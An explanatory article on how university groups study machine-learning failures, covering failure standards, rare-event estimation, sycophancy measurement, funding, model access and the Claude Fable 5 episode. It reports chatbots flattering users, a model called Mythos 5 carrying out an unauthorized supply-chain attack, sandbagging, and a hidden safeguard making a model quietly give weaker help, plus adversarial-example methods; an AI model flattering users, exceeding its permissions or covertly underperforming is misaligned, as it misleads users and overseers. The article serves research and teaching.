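# Empirical machine learning safety research in universities: how academic groups study the failures of learned systems

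## What a university study of machine-learning failure is

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Programs made this way sort photographs, filter spam and hold conversations, and they sometimes fail in ways their makers did not expect. Since the 2000s, university research groups have run experiments on these programs to find out when, how often and why they fail. This work is part of AI safety, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes as research to identify, prevent and mitigate unintended behaviour in AI systems.

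### Models, training and weights

One example of a learned system is a program, or model, that sorts small photographs into ten classes, including birds, ships and trucks. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for building such a model, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is represented as a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. The model passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic and produces ten scores, one per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score.

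The result of the arithmetic depends on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each step feeds the next. Training means giving the model an image, comparing its answer with the correct label, adjusting the weights so that the answer would have been less wrong, and repeating this many thousands of times. Nobody has to write a rule for recognising a ship, because the model learns from the labelled images. A model could do well on the training images just by memorising them, so CIFAR-10 sets aside 10,000 images for testing, 1,000 from each class. Krizhevsky's own early network got 18% of the test images wrong, and later networks get far fewer wrong.

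A chatbot such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B ("8B" means eight billion weights) works on the same principle, with text in place of pixels. It assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. This makes a chatbot's failures harder to count than a classifier's.

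Developers train chatbots in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes a first stage in which a model learns from an immense body of text over weeks or months. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which can turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so university groups nearly always study models that others have trained.

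How much academic researchers can learn about a model depends on what its developer releases. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may include filters or several models, so a researcher who sees a refusal can't tell which component produced it. Researchers use a closed model by typing into the product's website or paying for an API, which lets their own code send inputs and receive outputs. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, a description of its design and enough code to run it. Anyone who downloads it can see the probability of every possible next word, inspect the intermediate numbers or fine-tune the model.

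### A failure needs a standard

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. The definition applies directly to learned models, where a failure is behaviour that departs from a stated standard. Researchers can count failures only after someone has stated that standard.

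In CIFAR-10, the "automobile" class includes sedans and SUVs, the "truck" class includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickups. If a classifier labels a pickup "truck", most people would accept that, but under the dataset's rules the label is neither right nor wrong because pickups are excluded. Anyone who wants an error rate for ordinary street photographs has to decide how to count pickups first, and two groups that decide differently will publish different rates for the same model.

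The standard is harder to write for a chatbot. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used the rules that some developers publish for how their models should behave. The group, mostly at Stanford, had a language model write 2,360 test prompts from the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the prompts to 16 models, and used language models to judge the responses. When a company's own model was the judge, Anthropic's model complied with its developer's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76%, and Google's 64%.

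Nearly every model scored low on OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm. The rule requires the assistant to help in a dangerous situation but to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. The judges therefore failed models that explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, and they are surely right, since CPR would have prevented the harm. Under the definition Avižienis and colleagues gave, a service can fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification describes the job badly. A low score alone doesn't show which has happened, so someone has to read the answers.

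Sometimes the designer has not written a rule for the system to break. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. Its example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, when its designer never mentioned vases. To study such a robot, a researcher has to write the missing rule before the experiment starts, for instance as a limit on objects broken per hour.

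### Averages, worst cases and rare events

Once researchers have a standard, they still have to choose what to measure, and that depends partly on what they expect to cause failures. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) separates intentional failures, which an adversary causes, from unintentional ones. Averaging results over ordinary inputs is a reasonable way to start studying unintentional failures, but it helps little with intentional ones because an adversary doesn't pick inputs at random.

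The average error rate is the share of test items that a model gets wrong. A model that misclassifies 1,800 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has an error rate of 18%. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021) points out that the usual test set resembles the training data and that the usual score ignores how much harm each error does. Mistaking a truck for a bird counts the same as mistaking a cat for a dog, although only the truck error would matter to a driver.

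An average also hides how errors are distributed across tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks with software tools. They run each task several times, take the success rate p, and score consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks. If two agents each average 50% success over two tasks, one that always completes the first task and never the second scores 1, while one with an even chance on both scores 0. A user can avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it the second task.

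A worst case is the most damaging result that anyone can find within stated limits. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small classifier of handwritten digits that misread 1.64% of its test images. They took training images, on which it made no errors, and searched for the smallest change to each one that would change the classifier's answer. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes averaging 0.058 made the classifier misread every image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

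A rare event is a failure with a small probability on any one try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five chatbots 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that would fool people into revealing their bank details. They used no tricks to get around the chatbots' training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always picking the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request, with each word picked partly at random, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer, though for many of them the chance on any one try was tiny. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on the single-answer test but reached only 64% with repeated sampling, so the single-answer test had missed a real difference between the two chatbots.

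Small chances of failure matter when a system handles many requests. If a million requests arrive each day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls the chance of at least one failure the aggregate risk and distinguishes it from the worst-query risk, the failure probability of the single most dangerous request in the set.

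Measuring such chances directly takes many trials. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) notes that confidence in a failure rate below ε requires at least 1/ε trials. A model that fails at rate ε gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^n, which drops below 5% only when n reaches about 3/ε. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is about three million trials without a failure.

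Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate from fewer answers. They altered the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more readily, drew answers from this altered version, and corrected for the alteration. Each harmful answer x gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are its probabilities under the original and altered models. An answer that the altered version gives a thousand times more readily therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers estimates the original model's failure rate. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near one in ten thousand. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so it can't be used through a chat window, and its estimates are reliable only if the altered version misbehaves in the same ways as the original.

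Researchers disagree about whether average or worst-case outcomes should take priority. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety work has to put bounds on the worst outcomes, as nuclear regulators do, because the mean is the wrong measure when a few failures do most of the harm. That argument is persuasive for a system that could do something irreversible, but the owner of a program that sorts holiday photographs probably wants to know the average.

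### The main kinds of study

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorts them into eight types of risk, from noisy data to a lack of monitoring. The search ended in November 2023, so it missed most of the work on chatbots. Sorting by what the researchers do gives a shorter list.

| Kind of study | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
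| Chosen inputs | Can someone who wants the model to fail find an input that makes it fail? | Alter a picture of a ship, pixel by pixel, until the classifier answers "bird" |
| Changed conditions | Does the model still work on data unlike its training data? | Photograph the same ten classes at night |
| Benchmarks | How often does the model fail on a fixed set of tasks, and how do other models compare? | Put the same 313 harmful requests to five chatbots |
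| Failures produced on purpose | What kind of training brings the failure about, and what removes it? | Fine-tune a small chatbot on flattering answers, then check whether it flatters on other subjects |
| Internal analysis | Which part of the model's computation produces the failure? | Find the internal activity that goes with refusing a request, and suppress it |
| Studies with people | What happens when people rely on the system? | Give volunteers a chatbot that is sometimes wrong and count how often they follow it |

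One paper often combines several of these. Angell and colleagues started from a benchmark and used a technique from internal analysis to learn more from it. The kinds differ in what their results can establish. A single altered image can prove that a classifier can be fooled, but a failed search for one proves very little because a better search might succeed.

The oldest line of research studies inputs chosen to make a system fail. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a filter and leave the message readable. A 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues extended the subject to the large neural networks then taking over image recognition, and introduced it to many researchers who didn't know about the spam work. Biggio and Roli complain that these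 newcomers rediscovered known results. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, turned attention to accidents that happen without an attacker. They proposed five problems for experiment: harmful side effects, systems that score well without doing the intended task, supervision that is impractical to give often, dangerous trial and error during learning, and conditions that differ from those in training. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought language models to the public, much of the field switched to studying them.

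### Who does the work

A professor and a few doctoral students usually carry out the study, often with partners at another university. The students write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, while the professor raises the money and argues with them about what the results mean. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which have fixed submission deadlines and where referees read full papers. Projects have to fit these deadlines, so they tend to study one well-defined failure in a handful of models.

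The paper by Angell and colleagues is a fairly typical example. It has seven authors at New York University and Columbia, three of them joint first authors. It appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026, and its first page links to the code. Four of the five chatbots it tests are small by current standards, with between one and eight billion weights. Released code and open weights let another group repeat the tests, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can repeat a model's training without its data and training code.

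Other organisations run similar tests under different conditions. A safety team inside an AI company can examine versions of the company's models that the public has never seen and press for changes before release. The company also has a say in what the team publishes.

A government institute works for ministers and officials. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has over 100 technical staff. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for risks to national security and public safety, and works directly with their developers. It also publishes research, including an October 2026 analysis of why a model called Mythos 5 had carried out an unauthorized supply-chain attack.

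A nonprofit evaluator gets most of its money from donations. METR, which tests frontier models, takes no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

A university group usually has less access than any of these, but more freedom to choose what it studies. It can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and it has no client waiting for the results. In practice, the boundaries between university and company research are loose. The 2013 paper on adversarial examples had authors at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, and Biggio and Roli list both the University of Cagliari and a company as affiliations.

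## Choosing a failure to study

Safety studies often begin with a worry that is too vague to test, such as "chatbots flatter users." To test it, a research group has to decide which system to study, what prompts to give it, which replies count as flattery, what to compare them with, and what result would show that the worry is wrong. Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, and their studies of it show how much each decision can change the answer.

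### From a worry to a testable claim

Sycophancy is hard to define. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word used for behaviours ranging from agreeing with a false statement to holding back criticism. They also surveyed 106 experts. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophancy. Changing the definition can reverse how models rank. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how models treat people who ask for personal advice.

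Sycophancy about facts is the easiest kind to measure. A researcher asks a question with a known answer, adds that the user believes a wrong one, and counts how often the model agrees. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and that the rate changed little whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced.

Personal advice has no answer key against which to check a model's replies. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced ELEPHANT, instead defines a reply as sycophantic if it protects the asker's "face" to excess. The term comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman and means the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. To measure this kind of sycophancy, the paper splits it into five behaviours that a rater can mark as present or absent, such as reassuring the asker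 without criticism or accepting a doubtful premise in the question.

Measuring "excess" requires a comparison, so the researchers collected 3,027 advice questions that people had already answered. The models accepted the asker's premise in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for humans. The gap was much wider for emotional reassurance, which appeared in 76% of model replies and 22% of human ones. Human replies are only a reference point, since people can be too harsh as well as too kind.

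The choice of inputs can provide a firmer standard. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel and other users vote on who was at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the writer. On average the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. For general advice questions the group used an "action endorsement rate", A/(A + R), where A is the number of replies that explicitly approve of what the asker did and R the number that explicitly don't. Excluding replies that do neither left only 885 of 3,027 for the median model, so the rate describes less than a third of its replies. The finding held when the group also counted implicit approval.

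Another way to get a comparison is to keep the situation fixed and change one thing about the user. *SyPS* (2026) has eight versions of every prompt, six of which open with a short line that makes the user sound, for example, confident, doubtful or upset. If a sycophantic reply scores 1 and any other reply 0, the effect of a line is the average score with it minus the average score without it. Since the situation is the same, the difference has to come from the added line or from chance. *BASIL* (2025) points out that the added line may contain evidence. If a user mentions having looked the answer up, a model that changes its answer may be behaving rationally. The line should therefore show only what the user wants to hear.

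Exactly which system a study tests matters more than most researchers acknowledge, because the same chatbot can behave differently through its API and on its website. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four chatbots the same prompts through their APIs and their consumer websites. ChatGPT's replies were sycophantic 63.6% of the time through the API and 81.6% on the website. In one test, a chatbot judged each quarrel twice, once from each side's account, and failed if it cleared both sides. DeepSeek failed on 82.3% of quarrels through the API and 43.0% on its website. An earlier review co-written by Peters found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on APIs. The results of those studies may be accurate for the APIs but not for what the public sees.

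The last item is the result that would count against the claim. Klem and Peters preregistered their analysis by publicly filing the plan in advance, so they could not pick a convenient test afterwards. They compared each chatbot's website with its API on four kinds of sycophancy. With so many comparisons, some will look significant by luck, so they tightened the threshold. For a batch of 12 tests, they divided the usual 5% by 12, which gives about 0.4%. The idea that websites make chatbots more flattering did not hold in every comparison. ChatGPT and DeepSeek showed no significant difference in how often they validated the user, and Gemini accepted the user's framing slightly less often on its website.

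A testable version of the original worry might be that ChatGPT-5.3, used through its website, will clear both parties to a quarrel more often when each tells the story in the first person than when a neutral narrator describes what each did. The inputs are 1,000 quarrels in which forum users blamed one side. If the first-person rate is no higher than the narrator rate, the claim is false. The comparison with a narrator is needed because a model might clear both sides by being lenient with everybody, which would be poor judgement but not flattery.

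### What researchers choose

A census published in 2026 gives the best overall picture of which subjects get studied. It counts 2,328 safety papers among all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. In 2019 there were nine, or 0.3% of that year's papers. The share was still only 1.5% in 2023, then rose to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

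Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Alignment training, which tries to make models behave as intended, has 457. Adversarial robustness, which grew out of work on adversarial examples, was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 but now has 298. Part of its decline may be due to relabelling, since another 286 papers are about red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful behaviour, usually from chatbots. Even together, these two topics have fewer papers than interpretability. Some much-discussed topics have very few papers. Five are about models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw, and two are about the welfare of AI systems.

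These figures depend on how a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, categorised each paper from its title and abstract alone. The census covers only the conferences' main programmes, which leave out workshop papers, preprints and company reports. Much safety research appears there, so a topic with five papers in the census may have many more elsewhere. The census also doesn't separate university papers from company papers, so it can't show whether academics in particular have moved towards interpretability.

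The count also depends on the categories. In the census, "AI safety" covered only advanced systems and models that pursue the wrong goals. Truthfulness, reliability and explanation were in a separate class, and ethics and fairness in another. A paper on classifiers that cope with mislabelled photographs would probably not count as safety under this scheme, but work of that kind is the largest group in the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh.

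### Broad and narrow meanings of safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two indexes of academic publications for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers linked to 11 influential works, which gave 2,783 candidates. After reading these, they kept 383. The most common concern in those papers was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, the category that includes papers on extinction.

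They conclude that AI safety belongs with the safety engineering of aircraft and medicines, and that people should stop treating it as mainly a matter of human extinction. They argue that this narrow definition drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general.

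The review shows that a great deal of practical safety work exists, but the proportions it reports are less informative. A search for "robust" was bound to return papers on noisy data, because "robust" is the standard word for methods that tolerate noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the search also largely missed preprints and online forums, where much of the writing on extinction appears.

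In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) answers two arguments for the narrower meaning. The first is that repairs to today's systems may not work on a system far more capable than people. She replies that safety engineering has always advanced in steps, as when decades of learning from failures turned early aircraft inspections into strict airworthiness rules. The second is that the threat of extinction focuses attention and funding. She grants that this focus has value but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research.

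Her second reply is stronger than her first. Aviation could learn from crashes because the industry, and nearly everyone else, survived each one and could try again. People who worry about extinction have in mind a failure that nobody would survive to investigate. The dispute has practical consequences for a doctoral student, because whether a study of noisy hospital data counts as safety research depends on what a funder or referee means by "safety".

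### Two literatures

Alongside safety research, a second body of work, usually called AI ethics, covers discrimination, accountability and the harm that systems already do. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

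That number probably overstates the separation. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a paper together automatically share part of their label. Many authors also work on both sides, and 51% of those with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The divide still appears in a second map, which avoids some of the labelling problem by linking papers that have an author in common, and 71.2% of its links are within one side. It also appears in chains of co-authors, which connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random.

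Part of the reason is a disagreement over priorities. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Some engineers answer that calls for justice or inclusion are too general to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller call these the distraction argument and the scoping argument, and decline to judge between them.

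Ethics and safety papers overlap more in their subjects than in their authors. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found both groups working on unexplained decisions, unreliable benchmarks and malicious use. They also converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the two sets were. The distance has been shrinking, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this convergence may only reflect researchers using the same chatbots to polish their prose.

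Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy as a safety risk and people's emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics risk, though both can arise in the same conversation. A student who wants to study flattery could therefore easily miss relevant earlier work by reading only the safety literature or only the ethics literature.

### What steers the choice

Researchers choose topics for feasibility as well as importance. A doctorate usually lasts three to six years, and the student needs several publications from it. A failure that takes four years to appear, or that can only be studied with a hospital's cooperation, is a risky choice for a first project. Computing costs rule out other ideas.

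Sycophancy suits these conditions. Quarrels and verdicts on them are freely available on Reddit, and chatbots answer in seconds. Klem and Peters, a team of two, collected 57,000 replies. Even within this subject, researchers have concentrated on the part that is easiest to check. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models that openly give way on a verifiable fact. Only one dealt with models that quietly lower their standards to suit a user's supposed ability, which could matter a good deal to a student whose essays never get honest marks. The sample was not exhaustive, but it is hard to explain so large a gap by importance alone.

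Referees also reward novelty, and claiming a new kind of failure is easier than measuring an old one better. Ye and colleagues list four papers that divide sycophancy into three, two, four and three types, and the types overlap. Each paper could present something new, but their results are hard to combine.

### Who pays

Grants influence topics before anyone runs an experiment, because funders specify in their calls for proposals what the money is for. Philanthropic money is prominent in this field. In 2026 the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences invited proposals on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier systems, and tied them to its own research agenda. The first aim in *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* is to characterise and forecast misalignment, roughly the tendency of a model to learn goals its developers did not intend. A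 separate call covered interpretability and, according to UCSC's *Open call* (2026), limited a university's overheads to 10%.

Other programmes combine money from several funders. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* describes a call for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, funded by Schmidt Sciences, two Google organisations, the British government agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Britain's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts OpenAI's contribution at about a fifth of this.

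| Programme | Who provides the money | What a recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Schmidt Sciences | Up to $1 million, or $1–5 million, over one to three years |
| AI Interpretability | Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years |
| Multi-agent safety | Philanthropic, government and company funders jointly | Up to $300,000 or up to $1 million |
| Alignment Project | British government, OpenAI and others | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
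| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Monthly stipend, computing support and API credits |

OpenAI's external safety research fellowship is the most direct case of a company paying outsiders to study systems like its own. It runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and is open to people without academic posts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI staff mentor the fellows, and the company named the priority areas, including privacy, misuse and the oversight of agents. The fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Under these terms, a fellow could hardly study how commercial pressure affects a launch decision, whatever OpenAI's intentions.

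OpenAI says its gift to the Alignment Project doesn't influence which proposals win. It also argues that independent teams are useful because they can pursue ideas that fit no single company's plans. Both points are reasonable, and giving through a government institute puts some distance between the company and the researcher. But the assurance about influence comes from the donor itself and covers only the choice among submitted proposals. Researchers who hope for another grant or a job may avoid proposing an awkward subject even if nobody asks them to.

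Philanthropic funders have preferences too. In the 2026 census, 120 papers thank Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, while ten thank the next most common philanthropic funder. If Open Philanthropy's staff favour one theory of what might go wrong, that theory will get more tests. But a funder's interests don't always determine the conclusions. Schmidt Sciences, through a different programme, supported Kasirzadeh's work on the review that argued for a broader meaning of safety.

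The worry that company money biases research also needs to be turned into a testable claim. A study could compare applicants who narrowly won a company grant with applicants who narrowly missed one, and follow what both groups studied over the next few years. This would be better than comparing funded and unfunded researchers in general, because companies may fund people who already share their interests. If company money influences what researchers study, only the winners should drift towards the company's priorities. The study would still miss people who never applied, who may be the majority. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the census could check, only 150 had a visible link to any of the safety organisations or funders it tracked.

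## Getting a model and the computing power to test it

Once a research group has a testable claim, it needs the system the claim is about. It can train a small model, download an open-weight one, pay for an API, or ask a developer for special access. Groups usually choose based on cost, but each option also limits what they can conclude.

### Four ways to get a model

Training a small model gives a group the most control. The group can train one copy with a suspect set of examples and another without them, then see whether only the first copy fails. It can also repeat the training from different random starting points to check that the failure wasn't a fluke. These experiments can support a claim about what causes the failure in the small model, but the group needs separate evidence to show that the same cause operates in a chatbot a thousand times larger.

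A downloaded model is usually far more capable than anything a university could train, and the group's copy never changes. Researchers can use it to support claims about how often the model fails, how it compares with others, and some of what happens inside it. The main thing missing is usually the training data, and without it they can't be sure that the model hadn't already seen the test questions. A few families of models, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, come with their training data, training code and copies saved during training, which makes them the nearest substitute for training a model oneself.

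An API is often the only way to test a frontier model. Tests through an API show what the service returned on certain dates, and researchers can run them only while the developer offers the model and keeps their accounts open.

Special access can range from using an unreleased model to working inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes outside evaluators testing versions with and without training to refuse harmful requests. Comparing such versions helps separate what a model can do from what it will do, but other researchers can't repeat the comparison because they can't get the versions.

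### What a closed model can support

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues describe three problems with using closed models in research.

They call the first the versioning problem. A result is useful to other people only if they later test the same model, and developers change closed models often, sometimes without an announcement. Some products also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two researchers may get different systems on the same day. Developers eventually retire old models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments done on them.

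The credit assignment problem arises because a closed product may combine its language model with hidden instructions, web search, a calculator or filters. If one product beats another at arithmetic, researchers may not be able to tell whether it has a better model or used a calculator.

Closed products create an information restriction problem because they return little besides text. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model's writing is consistent with basic physics. One test uses a sentence about Marissa, who forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something instead. "Leaves" is an unusual but possible ending, and "water" is an impossible one. With open weights, the researcher can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. A closed model returns only the word it generates, which may be neither. The researcher could ask it which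 ending makes more sense, but that would measure skill at answering questions, which tends to favor larger, more heavily fine-tuned models.

The framework then matches these problems to the kind of conclusion a researcher wants to draw.

| Aim of the study | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a behaviour can happen at all | Yes | Yes |
| Get a solution that someone can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
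| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version is fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the version is fixed and the other components are accounted for | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from inputs and outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from the internal computation | No | Sometimes, since it may also take training data or code |

The "only if" entries are close to "no" in practice. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that let users choose an exact version, promised to keep it available and gave assurances that it would do both. They advise researchers to use open-weight models wherever possible, and want referees to be free to reject papers that ignore these problems.

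### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known study of a changing model dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save on computing, and they misread the result as proof.

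In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that all 500 numbers in the data were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that easy clues such as the last digit wouldn't help. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

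The original test was misleading because it contained only primes. Suppose a model answers "prime" with probability x whatever the number is. Its expected accuracy is x on primes and 1 − x on composites, so on an even mix it is (x + 1 − x)/2, or 50%, for any value of x. If x falls from 97.6% to 2.4%, accuracy on a test of primes falls by the same amount, though the model is no worse at telling primes from composites. GPT-4's written working also suggested that it was not checking the numbers. In one answer it listed every divisor it needed to try, then called the number prime without trying any of them.

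The study's programming test had a similar flaw. It checked whether a reply would run as a program exactly as written, not whether the code was correct. The June version had started adding explanatory text around its code, which made its replies fail the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do given the right prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. Models acquire most of their capabilities in the long first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and can change behaviour a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the paper hadn't shown any loss of capability.

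Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the test to include composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The March version was therefore doing more than guessing on the new questions, perhaps because some of the composites were easier to spot. The researchers attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked, which is also a change in behaviour. To show that the model had lost an ability, they would have needed to try many ways of prompting the June version to reason and find that none restored the old score.

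A change in behaviour can still break an experiment or product that depended on the old behaviour. At the time, OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in the study are no longer available, so nobody can rerun them to settle the remaining questions.

### Studying products anyway

Researchers can't avoid these problems by working only on open models, because hundreds of millions of people use the closed ones. Anyone who wants to know how a chatbot affects its users has to study the chatbot those people use. The same company's API may be a poor substitute for the chatbot, as Klem and Peters found.

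Michaelov and colleagues accept this case, and they also accept closed models for existence proofs. One recorded conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice proves that this can happen, even if the developer later changes the chatbot. Their draft checklist for authors allows a paper to use an unstable system if the authors explain why, for example because they are studying how people interact with a very common product.

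Elsewhere they are too strict, asking what anyone learns from work on closed models if none of its inferences are reliable. A careful measurement of a product in March still shows what its users received in March, much as an opinion poll remains informative after opinions change. It would be a mistake to present the result as a lasting property of the model. Researchers can guard against that by reporting the dates, product, settings and exact prompts, and by keeping every reply.

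### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

With Claude Fable 5, researchers faced most of these difficulties in about three weeks. Anthropic released the model on June 9 with a 319-page system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. One paragraph in the card disclosed that Fable would give weaker help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them, and that users would not see when this happened. Willison (2026), a blogger who preserved the original wording, quotes the methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

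At that rate, a typical study with 2,000 prompts would have fewer than one affected prompt on average. A study of how well models do AI research would be affected much more, because its prompts are the kind the safeguard targeted. If Fable could complete 60% of the tasks at full strength and 30% when weakened, and the safeguard caught half of them, the study would report 45%, and the replies would not reveal why. A researcher looking for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, might have noticed the lower performance and blamed the model instead of the developer's safeguard.

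Researchers objected at once. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". By June 10 Anthropic had announced that it would make the safeguards visible. It apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In a fuller statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones could be narrower and ready sooner. That is a real engineering advantage, but hiding the safeguards harmed anyone who was using Fable to take measurements.

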